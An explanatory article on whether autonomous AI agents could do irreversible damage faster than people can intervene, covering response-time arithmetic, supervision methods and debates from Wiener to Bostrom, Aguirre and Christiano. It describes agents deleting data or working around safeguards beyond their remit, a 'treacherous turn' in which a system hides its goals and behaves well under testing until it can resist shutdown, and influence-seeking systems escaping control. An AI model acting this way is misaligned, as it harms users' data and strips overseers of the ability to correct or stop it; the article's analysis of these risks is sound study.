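# Whether autonomous AI agents could do serious damage before people can stop them

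## Agents, destructive actions and the time available to stop them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing data. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent receives a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program or tidying a customer database, and works towards it over many steps with little human review of each. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, describes agents as having entered the mainstream, with people using them to produce software, conduct business and automate personal tasks.

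An agent needs access to files, accounts and services that people depend on to do its work, and that access also lets it do damage. It can delete the wrong records, or publish private ones, in less time than a person takes to read a line of its output. Researchers disagree about whether agents could do serious damage before anyone can stop them. Some think agents can act too fast for people to intervene. Others expect the main danger to build up gradually, so that speed matters less. Still others trust ordinary engineering, such as narrow permissions and backups, to keep agents in check.

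### The agent loop

An agent combines a language model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which takes the result into account in its next output. This cycle repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

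This cycle runs without pausing for a person except where a designer or user has set it to. Each tool call takes effect when the program executes it, so the changes are already in place by the time the user reads that the work is finished.

The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of routes to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a safety assessment should cover the model together with its tools, memory, credentials and surroundings. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter that database directly, however capable its model, though it may still cause harm in other ways. Such limits can have gaps. For example, Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover external tools that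 users connect.

### Destructive and irreversible actions

A destructive action deletes, damages, exposes or takes over something its owner did not agree to lose. The owner's agreement matters because agents routinely delete files on request. A destructive action is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost in the time that matters. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that can revise their work, similarly defines an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if the cost of compensating is prohibitive. Irreversibility therefore depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. A company whose database is deleted may recover in an afternoon if it has a good backup, but may go out of business if it doesn't.

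*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| Restorable | A saved earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
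| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

Disclosure belongs in the last row because of the condition about outsiders. Restoring a file from a backup does not make its contents secret again once outsiders have seen them.

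Even when an agent's action can be undone, undoing it may destroy other work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, followed this with someone else's edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent began. This erased the other person's work in all four test files. A procedure that merged the versions preserved it, but did not go ahead when both edits touched the same line. These were small artificial tests, but they suggest that slow detection can increase both the damage and the amount of legitimate work that a crude repair would destroy.

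Deciding which class an action belongs to also takes judgement. The two researchers drafted labels for 536 real tools and classed 115 as irreversible. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a more serious class. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

### Error, misalignment and misuse

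An agent can take the same destructive action for different reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes mistakes, misalignment and misuse. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In misuse, a person instructs the system to cause harm.

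Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases that a model has absorbed in training and harm that it makes no attempt to hide. For ordinary agents, it is useful to define misaligned behaviour more plainly, as behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended because of how the model reasons or what it pursues. The model need not be hostile or conscious.

An agent told to free up disk space might delete a folder of family photographs. If it mistook the photographs for temporary files, it made an error. If it recognised in its reasoning that the owner would want to keep them but deleted them anyway to complete the task, it was misaligned. If an intruder had taken over the account and ordered the deletion, that was misuse. The photographs disappear equally fast in each case, but the chances of stopping the agent differ. Better information might have prevented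 the error. A misaligned agent may work around an obstacle, and an intruder can choose a time when nobody is watching.

Real cases can mix these causes. Shah and colleagues also distinguish structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. They expect mistakes to cause far less severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. However, their threshold for "severe" is significant harm to humanity, and a mistake far below that threshold can still ruin a company.

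### Three kinds of supervision

Under prior approval, a person must agree to an action before the agent takes it. Under watch-and-stop supervision, the agent acts freely and a person interrupts when something looks wrong. Under after-the-fact review, a person examines a record of what the agent did. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes an "approver", a user whom the agent consults about consequential actions, from an "observer", who has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. Many products combine these methods. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, records for each agent which actions need approval, how users can see what it does and whether it has a stop control.

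The methods differ in how much time they give a person to stop an action. Prior approval delays the action for as long as the person needs, so the agent's speed gives it no advantage. It works only if the person examines each request, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Watch-and-stop supervision requires the person to notice a harmful action and stop it before the agent finishes. Review afterwards cannot prevent the action under review, but it can reveal damage while repair is still possible, or lead someone to change the agent's permissions before the next task. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends real-time intervention, including a confirmation prompt before any high-impact step.

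A person who notices trouble must also be able to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what this requires: authority, relevant skill, willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation, and an available intervention that addresses the risk. An engineer who sees an agent deleting files at night but lacks permission to cut off its access can do little to stop it.

### Comparing the times

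Security specialists have long treated defence as a comparison of times. Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, wrote in Times Higher Education that a computer network is secure if its protection holds for longer than the defenders need to detect an attack and react to it. He gives the example of a jewellery shop where the alarm takes one second to go off and the police take 120 seconds to arrive. If the window offers no resistance, robbers have 121 seconds to work, so the shop is safe only if the glass holds for longer than that.

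Fast detection may achieve little if nobody is available to respond. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 and told ground control about it himself. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

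For agents it helps to divide the reaction into deciding and stopping. People or automatic systems can prevent a harm only if

*detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to irreversible harm*

with both sides measured from the first detectable sign of trouble. The left side is the response time. The right side is the intervention window, which closes when nobody can prevent the harm any longer.

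Some harm happens all at once and some accumulates. Where it accumulates, a late response still saves something, and the loss is roughly

*loss ≈ rate of damage × response time, up to the total at stake*

with the response time now running from the moment the damage begins.

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a database of 600,000 customer records, and the agent starts deleting genuine records at 200 a second. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes. The engineer on call takes 10 minutes to understand the problem and choose a response, then 2 more to withdraw the agent's access. In those 17 minutes, the company loses about 204,000 records. An alarm after 10 seconds would reduce the loss only to 146,000, because the engineer would still need 12 minutes. An automatic stop, which doesn't wait for a person, could end the deletions after 1,000 records, or 5 seconds.

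Suppose instead that the agent erases the whole database with one command that takes 2 seconds. All 600,000 records are lost, whether the engineer needs 17 minutes or one minute to stop the agent. But if the company keeps a backup for seven days where the agent cannot reach it, the loss becomes irreversible only when that copy expires, so 17 minutes is ample time to respond. The backup would not help if the agent had published the records.

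The loss formula is based on a steady rate of loss. If an agent starts other agents, losses may accelerate, and each minute of delay would then add more loss than the one before.

Human attackers already succeed fairly often before defenders can stop them. In a public database of security breaches, Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking or malware incidents with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only five incidents had an exact figure for how long the attackers took to extract data, ranging from two days to two months. In the four of these that also had a specific discovery time, the attackers extracted the data before the victim noticed. This is a tiny sample of disclosed breaches and gives no rate for agents, but it shows that attackers can outpace defenders without working at machine speed.

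### Seconds, days and decades

Arguments about how fast agents can cause harm often mix events of very different sizes. The smallest is a single command, which may do its damage in seconds. Coding agents have already lost their users' data this way. A person who is only watching has almost no chance of stopping such a command, so the outcome depends on safeguards set up beforehand, such as an approval step or a backup.

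A long operation with many steps takes hours or days. An agent that breaks into a company's systems, for instance, may have to find a way in, obtain further access and locate something of value. Each step could alert defenders, so they may have a long time to intervene even though each command is quick. Agents have carried out real operations of this kind. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

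The largest event is a society-wide loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down the AI systems that matter and have no clear way to regain that ability. Nobody has observed one, and estimates of how long it would take range from hours to decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and distinguishes a "decisive" loss, an open and quick takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the failure.

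Evidence about one of these scales is, by itself, only weak evidence about the others. If an agent deletes a database in two seconds, it does not follow that a society could lose control in an afternoon, since that would require many more steps and the failure of many more safeguards. The slowness of social change also does not protect a database from sudden deletion.

### When stopping the agent is not enough

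The comparison of times leaves out harm that sometimes continues after a successful stop. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off a model can be an effective safeguard when the model runs on known machines. It may achieve much less if other copies are running, or if people and other programs have already acted on the agent's output. For example, a bank may still process a payment after the agent that requested it has been switched off.

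Stopping an agent can also do harm. If it is stopped halfway through moving a company's data, both the old and the new system may be unusable. Operators of a hospital or power network that depends on an agent may hesitate to turn the agent off at all. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is always feasible for agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, but agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. A system can be returned to an earlier state only if a safe one exists, and after an irreversible action there may be none.

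## The view that machines can act too fast for people to stop them

Some researchers argue that people cannot be the main safeguard against a fast machine, because it can do the damage before they can notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this argument in 1960 about computers much less capable than people. More recent writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, apply it mainly to systems more capable than people.

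### Wiener's two time scales

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine, but said that they may do so too late. Machines already did some tasks far faster than people, so an operator might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and stop.

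Wiener wrote that machines often outperform people at particular tasks without being more intelligent than them, so his argument applies to an ordinary agent that deletes files as well as to a hypothetical superhuman one.

Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing that one should. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but be unable to stand, because the brain doesn't receive signals about the body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know until too late when to use it. Stopping the machine may take a fraction of a second, while detecting the problem and deciding to act take far too long.

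Two of Wiener's examples show different causes of delay. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy sees the flood at once, so his delay comes from deciding what to do. In the other example, a factory owner programs his bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that the bottles cannot be sold. He had plenty of time to switch the factory off, but did not know that he needed to. A machine that is not fast in any ordinary sense can therefore do serious damage before its owner stops it, if he learns of the harm late enough.

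Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. Writers on AI often quote this sentence. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) presents it as an early statement of the problem of giving machines the right objectives, but leaves out the clause about speed. That clause gives Wiener's reason, because if people could reliably stop a machine halfway, they could give it a rough purpose and correct it as they went.

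He thought the danger might extend to war. Learning machines might one day decide when to launch weapons, and since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Burck's (1964) Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* reported a related worry from David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck objected that such warnings were based on supposition and extrapolation, but added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem.

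Wiener did not think disaster was inevitable. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" by people who did not know what machines could and could not do.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had programmed a computer to play checkers, replied to Norbert Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. *The Original AI Doomer*, Pessimists Archive's sceptical history of the dispute, quotes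 this last remark with the phrase "Wiener to the contrary".

Wiener and Samuel drew different conclusions from the same facts about checkers programs. Wiener observed that learning programs could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and inferred that the programmer no longer had complete control over them. Samuel told Burck that his program won only because its memory and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no information or technique that a person could not know. He accepted that the machine was much faster, but denied that this made it independent. He expected people to stay in control because building more capable machines would require them to understand more, which would increase their control.

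Samuel's point about intentions does little to weaken the argument from speed. The bottle factory has no will, and it does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. Wiener's argument requires only that an instruction be faulty and that people discover the fault late. Both can happen when someone gives a coding agent a carelessly worded task.

The link Samuel drew between building a machine and understanding it has also weakened. He assumed that people would have to spell out how a machine should proceed, but developers now train models on large amounts of data instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, notes that developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or predict how it will fail.

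Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". This was a reasonable view at the time, since computers had spread widely and brought large benefits. But in the same comments Samuel wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain, and he did not explain how a person could supervise something that fast once it was free to act.

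### How fast abilities might grow

Wiener was concerned with the speed of a machine's actions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered how quickly a machine's abilities might grow. He used "takeoff" for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of people in almost every field. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives his three categories:

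- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

The speed of takeoff matters because institutions work slowly. A government could pass and revise laws during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one it could rely only on what it had already prepared.

Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

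Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Now suppose that the system takes over the research, and that its effort is proportional to its own intelligence, *I*. With effort *aI* and constant recalcitrance *R*, the rate of change is *(a/R)I*, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But if each improvement also makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance is *rI*, the two *I*s cancel and intelligence again rises at a constant rate, *a/r*.

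So even if AI systems did all the research, the speed of a takeoff would depend on how quickly the remaining problems became harder. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he gave several reasons to think that AI systems might be easy to improve. People can copy and edit software, and can run it on more hardware. He also followed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a system might cross the whole human range quickly. In another of his scenarios, a single missing component holds a system back until programmers supply it. This partly assumes its conclusion, because it produces a takeoff within days only if the missing component can itself improve within days.

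A fast takeoff would undermine safeguards in a way that a quick command does not, because safeguards that a company tested one day might have to hold the next day against a far more capable system.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom also argued that people might see no sign of trouble until it is too late. In what he called a "treacherous turn", a system behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaviour would lead people to correct it or switch it off. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it pursues its own goals without warning.

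He described how careful developers might miss this. For years they see that more intelligent systems have fewer accidents, and conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. They test their newest system in a sandbox, where it cooperates and shows good judgement. After some adjustments the results are as good as they could be, so the developers release it. Their rule fails once the system is able to win a conflict with them.

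Tests would be poor evidence in such a case. Suppose the developers think a system is equally likely to be safe or to be waiting for a chance to do damage. If either kind of system would pass every test, even a thousand passes would not change the odds. Only a test that a waiting system would sometimes fail could change them.

A treacherous turn also shortens the intervention window, even if the system acts no faster. The window opens at the first detectable sign of trouble, so if a system prepares for six months but shows no such sign until the last hour, people have one hour to stop it. A treacherous turn could therefore defeat human supervision even during a slow takeoff.

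However, the scenario requires a system that has goals extending well beyond its current task, recognises that people would object to them, hides its plans, and judges correctly when it is strong enough to act. Bostrom thought that even reading a system's thoughts might not help if the system expected people to read them. But it may be hard for a system to make its reasoning look innocent and still use it to plan, especially while it is learning to deceive. A clumsy early attempt could alert its developers. The main question is whether systems would make such attempts while people could still catch them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which is one of the abilities the scenario requires.

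In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and must get everything right on the first system that is strong enough. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive this one. Their argument depends more on a takeover being permanent than on it being fast. A takeover that took a year would still allow no second attempt, although people would have longer to resist it.

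### The slow chief executive

In March 2025, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence, and that people should decline to build it. He developed the case later that year in an essay called *Control Inversion*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology. The essay sets out five requirements for "meaningful human control":

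- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** people can change what it is trying to achieve.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** people can set limits that it does not cross.
- **Decision override:** people can reverse or block a particular decision.
- **Emergency shutdown:** people can turn it off.

Speed does not threaten all five equally. Someone has to act in time to override a decision or shut a system down in an emergency. Comprehensibility also depends on timing, because an explanation of an action is of little use for control once the action has taken effect. But people can set boundaries and goals before a system starts, so these fail mainly if the boundaries have gaps or the system finds a way around them.

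Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as the executive does. Fifty weeks pass at the company during one of the executive's weeks, and nearly 17 days pass during eight hours of sleep. If the company needs ten decisions from the executive on each of its days, the executive receives 500 requests a day and, working eight hours, has less than a minute for each.

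In this story, as retold by Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, well-meaning employees route decisions around an executive who is rarely available, and the company gradually transfers authority to itself. This failure differs from the treacherous turn because the staff do not rebel. The executive might approve of everything the company did and still have stopped controlling it. Aguirre therefore separates control from alignment, and argues that a large enough difference in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless even over a perfectly aligned system.

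The analogy shows how quickly it becomes impractical to approve each action, but it is a weaker argument against other kinds of control. A real chief executive does not approve every decision. Budgets, audits and rules about who may sign a contract limit what staff can do while the executive is asleep. An executive could also order the company to stop work each evening. An AI system can likewise wait for its operator, and the main drawback is lost time.

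Aguirre replies that people will be unwilling to accept that trade-off. Companies and countries are racing to build more capable systems, and those that delegate more can move faster than those that stop to check. He also argues that control over a superintelligence would be adversarial, and that people would lose a contest with something faster and more strategic than they are, whatever restrictions they imposed at the start. This second reply goes beyond the analogy, in which the executive's staff are well-meaning, and assumes that the system would resist.

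Aguirre does accept that developers might in theory build controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications, if they expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice.

### Fewer chances to intervene

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues make a more modest claim about the agents people already use. They write that agent failures can cause greater harm "because humans have fewer chances to intervene". An agent's error can cause harm before anyone reviews it.

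This claim is more about missing checkpoints than about speed. If the user sees only the result, an agent that works all weekend may give them no more opportunity to intervene than one that finishes in a minute. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the work, said at a discussion covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that more autonomous AI "means less oversight". He said that agents can work on a problem for hours or days, whereas a chatbot keeps a person in the loop.

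Groups of agents may be even harder to stop. Bengio and colleagues describe a system in which a lead agent divides a research task among several others, and they warn that an error can pass from one agent to the next. Agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way at the same time, so an agent assigned to check another may overlook the same mistake. Evidence of such failures in deployed systems was limited when Bengio and colleagues wrote their review, which covers only work published before December 2025 and so predates the agent incidents of 2026.

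### The argument step by step

These writers differ in many ways, but their shared case can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents act faster than people can notice a problem, decide what to do and intervene.
2. Agents have real access to systems and data that people depend on.
3. Agents' reasoning can be misaligned, so an agent may take an action that nobody wanted.
4. Some harm cannot be undone.
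5. No other safeguard acts in time.

Therefore, an agent could do serious damage before anyone can stop it.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the five premises could be true of different agents or different actions. For example, an agent might be able to delete temporary files in a millisecond, which does no harm, and to send payments that nobody can recover but that take two days to clear. For the conclusion to follow, the same action must be unwanted, within the agent's reach, irreversible and faster than every available response.

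The premises also don't address the size of the harm. An agent might irreversibly destroy a draft that nobody wanted. To show that the damage could be serious, the argument needs a sixth premise, that the agent has access to something whose loss would be serious. The conclusion follows if all six premises hold in the same case.

The third premise is stronger than it needs to be. Mistakes and misuse can lead to the same action, so the argument doesn't depend on any agent being misaligned. Misalignment matters more to the fifth premise, because a misaligned agent may work around a safeguard.

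The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise. It fails wherever people apply prior approval properly, and also where the only harm is lost data and there is a protected backup. People who accept the first four premises can therefore reject the conclusion for any system with good enough protection.

Serious damage could also be possible but very rare, so the practical question is how often all the conditions for it occur together. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents carry out 50 million tasks a day and take a destructive action in one in every 100,000. That makes 500 destructive actions a day. If a tenth of these would cause serious and irreversible harm, and safeguards miss a fifth of those, ten tasks a day cause such harm, although the chance that any single task does is only one in five million. The total would be higher if safeguards tended to fail in the same cases as the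 agents.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act faster than people respond | Losses in automated trading, data deleted by coding agents, studies of how people supervise agents | People usually notice harmful actions and stop them in time |
| Agents have real access | Data deleted by coding agents, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | Narrow permissions that hold in practice |
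| Agents' reasoning can be misaligned | Investigations of why agents took harmful actions | Mistakes and misuse explain nearly all cases |
| Some harm cannot be undone | Attempts to recover deleted data, disclosure of private data | Owners usually recover what they lost at an acceptable cost |
| No other safeguard acts in time | Trading halts, approval steps, automatic limits, enforced delays | Safeguards stop most harmful actions before the damage is done |
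| The damage would be serious | The size of past losses, studies of possible routes to catastrophe | Losses stay small and local |

### Present agents and superhuman systems

For present agents, the first two premises are easy to accept, and the fourth is true of some actions, such as publishing a secret. Whether a safeguard acts in time then depends mostly on how a particular company has set up its systems, which can be checked by inspecting the permissions, testing the backups and counting the failures. What the agent can access also roughly limits the likely damage.

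For a superhuman system, every premise becomes more speculative, and several change their meaning. The system might gain access it was never given, so its initial permissions would no longer limit the damage. It might also look for weaknesses in the safeguards. The fifth premise would then be a prediction about how safeguards would fare against a capable opponent, which people could not settle by inspecting today's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, so this part of the case depends on what later systems can do.

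Evidence about one claim is therefore weak evidence about the other. Years of good behaviour would be reassuring about ordinary agents, whose mistakes tend to show up with use. They would count for much less against Bostrom's argument, because he expects a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. This makes his claim hard to refute by observation, and critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against it. The most useful evidence would come from tests that a deceptive system could not recognise as tests, or from methods that reveal a model's goals without relying on its behaviour.

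The two claims also lead to different remedies. A company worried about present agents can narrow their permissions, add delays and keep backups out of their reach. Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect such measures to work against a superhuman system, and they oppose building one on the current path.

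## The view that the danger is gradual and speed matters less

Other researchers accept that AI could do catastrophic damage but doubt that it would happen suddenly. They expect people to hand over work and decisions to AI systems over years, because each handover looks sensible at the time, and to discover later that they cannot take them back. People could have plenty of time to act and still fail to, and a faster emergency stop would do little good if nobody was willing or able to order one.

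### Christiano's two stories

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought AI catastrophe would probably not look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise, and told two stories he found more realistic.

The first begins with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning improves by trial and error against some measure, so it can reduce reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime. A police force that uses AI to bring down complaints may end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct, so people give that job to AI as well, and it again optimizes for something easy to measure.

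In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether the situation is bad. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

In the second story, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and a system that seeks influence would perform well in order to gain responsibility. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default. The systems would make themselves useful and look harmless, much as in the treacherous turn, but the behavior would be spread across many systems in society. Occasionally one would fail openly, such as an automated company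 that runs off with the money. People would respond to these cases, but reducing the wider risk might be expensive, and if they dealt well with every small failure, they might never see one large enough to convince them to spend the money.

Christiano's gradual account ends in a sudden failure that nobody can stop, but only after years in which people became dependent on the systems that fail. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few automated systems, and their failures disrupt others. Once people could not recover from such a failure, the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

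He wrote that both problems are worse when AI progresses quickly, and that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the usual picture. But he was scared even of a world with several years to respond. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he compared delegating work to AI on a mass scale with hiring 100 billion employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the new workforce could block any attempt to undo the change.

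Neither story gives much concrete detail. The first is easier to believe, because it needs no hidden goals and resembles what already happens when organisations pursue targets. The second depends on influence-seeking systems emerging and surviving their developers' attempts to remove them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "gradual disempowerment", a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. These institutions have served people partly because companies needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. That need weakens if AI systems can do the work. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence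 could be permanent and could happen without any AI system attacking anyone.

As people lost influence, they would also lose the means to correct what was going wrong. Citizens who object to how their government uses AI can normally strike or vote for someone else. But a strike achieves little if nobody needs their labour, and so does a vote if the winning politicians depend on AI advice that they cannot check. Citizens might therefore understand the problem well and still be unable to fix it.

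Tom Davidson, a researcher more worried about power-seeking AI, found this unconvincing in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that people would still own capital after their labour lost its value, and that AI systems could invest it for them. He also argued that the leaders of the main states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and that if developers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers would warn those leaders of any danger to their own power. Davidson thought such trends might well concentrate power in a few hands. But he guessed that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

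Jan Kulveit replied in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that formal power may stop being real power. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power subtly or gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was overthrown. This history looks more like a violent takeover, so it is poor support for a quiet one, but it does show that an office can keep its title long after someone else has taken its power.

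### What helps people keep control

In *AGI safety from first principles: Control* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the speed of AI development was one of several factors that would affect people's chances of keeping control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The others were how well people understood the systems, how tightly they restricted deployment, and how well companies and governments coordinated.

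If development takes decades, people may see weaker systems misbehave and agree on a response before stronger ones arrive. Developers could also restrict a system to answering questions on secure hardware, which would limit the harm at any speed. But the restriction would make the system less useful, so a developer that adopted it alone might lose customers to one that did not.

Ngo did not expect countries to coordinate just because they had time. Climate change is gradual and well documented, yet countries have not coordinated well enough to prevent it. The danger from future AI systems is harder to demonstrate in advance, while the profits from deploying them are immediate.

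### Having time and failing to use it

A person with enough time and a working off switch must still decide that stopping is worth the cost. An operator who considers only money should stop a system if

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the probability that a warning is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* is the cost of stopping.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ignoring a real warning about an AI agent would lead to a $10 million loss. When a company first uses the agent, stopping it costs $50,000, so the company should stop it whenever a warning has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. Five years later, the staff who could do the work by hand have left, and stopping the agent costs $2 million, which raises the threshold to 20%. If half the loss would fall on customers and the company ignores their share, the threshold is 40%. In the first year, a warning with a 10%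 chance of being real would have led the company to stop the agent. Now the company has just as much time to act, but its own figures justify leaving the agent running.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar problem in finance, medicine and infrastructure. An organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

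Time may also go unused because nobody is clearly responsible. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No*, argue that AI does not take control from people. They think people give it away, one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They set out separate conditions for keeping control:

- **Authority:** someone inside the organisation can stop the system, and someone answers for letting it run.
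- **Independent checks:** someone outside the organisation examines the decision and can do something if they disagree.
- **Time:** these people can act while intervention can still change the outcome.

Wiener and Aguirre are mainly concerned with the lack of time, but an organisation can have months to respond and still lack anyone with the authority to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Each leader controlled only their own company, and nobody had authority over the race between them.

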